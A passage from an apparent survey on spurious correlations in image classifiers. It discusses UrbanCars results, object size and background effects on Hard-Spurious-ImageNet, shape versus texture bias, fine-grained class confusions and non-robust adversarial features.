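Later results for UrbanCars vary so much that a method's ranking can depend on who ran it. The figures in the first column below come from Li and colleagues, except the one for SPARE, another method that infers groups. SPARE's figure comes from *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024). *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reran several methods three times each, and Wang and Lu averaged results over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16.

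| Method | Earlier results | *Peel, Don't Whack* | Wang and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4% | 20.0% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 25.1% | – |
| SPARE | 76.9% | 22.9% to 32.3% | – |
| Group DRO | 75.2% | 80.5% | 68.9% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 90.8% | – | 72.1% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how worst-group accuracy is defined. Later papers quote Li and colleagues' figures as worst-group accuracies, but the figures are averages over both types of car when both contexts conflict. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, standard training scores 37.1% on this average and 20.0% on its worst single group. The definition can't explain SPARE's result, which is only 52.6% on the more lenient average, even with its original optimiser.

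The Whac-A-Mole pattern was also less clear in the new runs. EIIL lost 7.2 points with a conflicting background and 10.1 with a conflicting neighbour, compared with 8.3 and 10.1 for standard training. ShortcutProbe, a more recent method, lost only about 3 points in either case and reached 88.5% on the worst group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also disputes that a method must know about a shortcut to reduce it, and reports that methods without context labels can weaken both labelled and unlabelled shortcuts on UrbanCars. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), CoBalT, which groups images by visual concepts it discovers, reached 80.0%. Suppressing one shortcut at the expense of another therefore seems to be a common but avoidable risk.

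In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that UrbanCars fixes the position and size of its misleading cues. They trained transformers on ImageNet-9 photographs with watermarks that varied in font, size and position. On shifted images, networks trained with informative backgrounds did worst, and those trained with informative watermarks did much better. When the training images had both cues, accuracy was between the two. Adding a weak shortcut can thus reduce a network's reliance on a stronger one, and removing the weak one could increase that reliance.

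Wang and Lu propose that corrections can also leave errors because they come after information from a misleading cue has spread through the network. They run a network on an image with and without the cue, then replace the features at the cue's location in one layer with those from the cue-free image. In early layers, this largely reverses the cue's effect on the prediction. From about 60% of the way through the network, on average, the replacement no longer does so, because the information has spread to other locations. Their method, Evidence Reset, corrects the features before that point and raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars to 77.3%, but it needs a mask of the cue for every image. The finding doesn't show that retraining the output layer comes too late, since a new output layer can change the weight of features from every location.

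#### Finding a second shortcut

Changing only the background can't reveal that a classifier relies on the neighbouring object. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports tests that swap one context feature and leave everything else the same. With standard training, swapping the background changed 22.9% of predictions, and swapping the neighbouring object changed 18.0%. This test keeps one context feature from compensating for another more directly than comparing group accuracies does, especially if researchers repeat it with both matching and conflicting values of the other feature.

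Every such test depends on someone suspecting the right feature. Researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li and colleagues described the carton watermark. ImageNet-W is now a routine check, and *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) reports that its modified attention mechanism improved both watermark measures in every model tested. But doing well on ImageNet-W is little evidence of how a model handles other text in an image. *SwordBench* (2026) adds watermarks that name a different class, such as "church", and suggests that DINOv2, which learns from images alone, doesn't learn to follow these words as CLIP and SigLIP do.

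### The object is small or off-centre

A classifier that uses no shortcuts can still fail because it gets too little evidence from the object. Fatima et al. built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to vary object size, position and background together. They cut out the rectangle around each ImageNet object, filled the hole in the photograph and pasted the resized rectangle onto a 224-by-224-pixel background. The rectangle is 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side, so it covers between a sixteenth and a quarter of the image. It appears in the centre or the top right corner, on its original background or a random one, which makes 12 groups.

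This differs greatly from ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the object covers about half the image on average and is usually near the centre. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.9% on the ordinary photographs.

| Object size | Centre, original background | Corner, original background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
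| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Shrinking a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 20 points even on its own background. Switching to a random background lowered accuracy by 12 points for the large object and 39 for the small one. Moving the object to the corner usually lowered accuracy less. ConvNeXt-Base performed best of the five networks tested, and a ResNet-50 scored 6.8% on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background.

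Fatima et al. interpret the larger background effect for small objects as heavy reliance on the background, but this effect can occur without the network giving the background more weight. As in the Waterbirds calculation, the same background evidence can outweigh the evidence from a small bird but not from a large one.

Some backgrounds cause many more errors than a random one. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima et al. chose classes that a network could often recognise from the scenery alone, such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball. They pasted dogs and box turtles onto backgrounds from these classes. With the smallest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 1.0% and the ResNet-50 scored zero. The filled backgrounds still contained clues to their original class, and possibly other objects, so a few of the predictions counted as errors may describe something that is in the picture.

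#### Why existing methods gained little

Heavy augmentation lowered accuracy in the hardest cases. A ResNet-50 trained with Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and automatically chosen edits was more accurate on ordinary photographs than one trained without augmentation (80.3% versus 76.1%). It was also more accurate on small, centred objects with their original background. But when objects were placed in the corner of a random background, it was less accurate at every object size, scoring 36.4% versus 46.6% on the largest objects.

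Fatima et al. also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 400 images per class. Of these, 320 were "easy", with medium or large objects on their original backgrounds, and only 40 were "hard", with small or medium objects on random backgrounds.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
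| Deep feature reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Deep feature reweighting added only 2.2 points on the hard images and lost 2.4 on the easy ones, as we would expect if the encoder extracts too little information from small objects. Just Train Twice lowered accuracy everywhere. Fatima et al. suggest that the images it emphasised made the task too difficult to learn.

Ordinary fine-tuning, meanwhile, gained 41 points from a training set in which only a tenth of the images were hard. When Fatima et al. fine-tuned on equal numbers from all 12 groups, the gap between easy and hard images narrowed further:

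| Object size, in the centre | Original background | Random background | Lost on a random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 77.2% | 75.3% | 1.9 points |
| 84 pixels | 73.4% | 69.8% | 3.6 points |
| 56 pixels | 62.3% | 54.6% | 7.7 points |

Existing methods therefore work better than the comparison with Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting suggests, at least if the developer can create balanced images that resemble the test images. The remaining errors are mostly due to the object's small size. Shrinking the object on its original background lowers the balanced network's accuracy by 14.9 points, about twice the drop from replacing the background behind the small object.

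A background-swap test with large, centred objects would miss errors caused by small object size, and so would ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A test on small objects with random backgrounds reveals errors but can't show whether size or background caused them. To find out, a developer has to change the object's size while keeping the background the same. If size is the cause, cropping to the object and enlarging it may help more than another method for ignoring the background.

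### Texture and shape

A clear, large object on a neutral background can still mislead a classifier. The cat with elephant skin comes from experiments by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the shape of one class with the texture of another and measured

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in about 22% of the answers that matched either class, while people chose it in about 96%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the class, raised the network's share of shape answers to about 81%.

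A high shape bias, like high invariance, doesn't imply many correct answers. Suppose a network gives the shape's class for 80 images out of 1,000, the texture's class for 20 and some other class for the remaining 900. Its shape bias is 80%, but it recognises the shape in only 8% of the images.

The 2019 conclusion that convolutional networks are biased towards texture has also become less certain. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that making two cues conflict is a poor way to measure how much a network needs either one. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured the loss of accuracy. By this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, the arrangement of edges and parts within a small area, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. These results may be compatible with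 those from 2019. A network may label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, yet lose more accuracy on normal photographs when local shape is suppressed than when texture is.

It is also unclear how much a developer gains by correcting such a bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Neither shape bias nor the networks' preferences for coarse or fine detail predicted how well they generalised across the full range of tests. Measuring shape bias is therefore not a good substitute for measuring accuracy on the images a classifier will receive.

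Unfamiliar textures cause many errors. Last Layer Ensemble reduced the ResNet-50's background gap to 3.8 points, but the model's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was only about 15%. Training only the output layer may limit the improvement, and style transfer also damages some of the local shape of objects in the images. Even so, a background test would not reveal such a severe failure.

Most tests in the earlier sections miss texture problems because they treat the animal's fur as part of the object. The fur moves with the animal to a new background, lies inside its mask and counts as "object" in a saliency map. Noise on the object would lower the accuracy of a network that relies on fur, which would raise its RFS. Stylised images and images with conflicting shape and texture are more informative. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looks for classes that a network can identify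 from a few spatial frequencies, which correspond to particular scales of detail, and links most of these shortcuts to texture. It then uses sketches, cartoons and paintings to compare accuracy on these classes with accuracy on other classes. This comparison can show whether the shortcut is associated with the loss of accuracy, a link that an average over all classes can hide.

### Confusions between similar classes

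Sometimes the classifier uses appropriate evidence that isn't specific enough to identify the class. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter*, CLIP labels a chimpanzee "siamang", a kind of gibbon, even though the map of important regions correctly covers the face. The face is good evidence that the animal is an ape but, at least as CLIP represents it, doesn't identify the species.

To count confusions between similar classes among the object-driven errors, the study used GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, to judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike. The study attributed 46.6% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to these confusions and 9.1% to the background. Other errors came from neighbouring objects, as when CLIP focused on a bucket or a squirrel instead of the labelled object.

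These figures are approximate. GPT-4o compared classes, so a pair of similar classes could count as a fine-grained confusion even if glare or an awkward pose caused the error. The background's share may also be too low, as on CounterAnimal. Still, the large difference between 46.6% and 9.1% suggests that most of CLIP's ImageNet errors would remain even if every background-driven error were removed.

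Many background tests can't detect confusion between species because their classes are too broad. ImageNet-9 counts both chimpanzees and siamangs as primates, and Waterbirds has only two classes of bird, so a classifier could score perfectly on both tests and still confuse species within a class. A table of which species the model confuses in images with clear objects and familiar backgrounds would reveal these errors. It wouldn't show whether better object features or legitimate context, such as the animal's habitat, would reduce them more.

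### Patterns that people can't see

Object evidence can also predict the label well and still be fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the class but a tiny change to the image can reverse what it indicates. One of their experiments on CIFAR-10 worked as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose the next class on the list as its new label.
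2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard network predicts the new label.
3. Train a second network only on these altered images and their new labels.
4. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Every training label looked wrong to a person, because the tiny changes hadn't altered the visible object. The second network still classified about 44% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible objects, it would have given those images the class after the correct one on the list, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

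The changes covered the whole image, so these patterns may not be on the object. If they are, a network can rely entirely on the object and still change its answer after an edit that nobody would notice. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the patterns help the network classify ordinary test images correctly. Swapping the background doesn't reveal it either, because the object's pixels stay almost unchanged.

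An adversarial attack confined to the object's mask would expose a classifier's vulnerability to small changes in the object itself. Adversarial training can reduce this vulnerability, but it can also increase reliance on backgrounds, particularly when the training uses ℓ2 attacks, so developers need to repeat the background tests afterwards.
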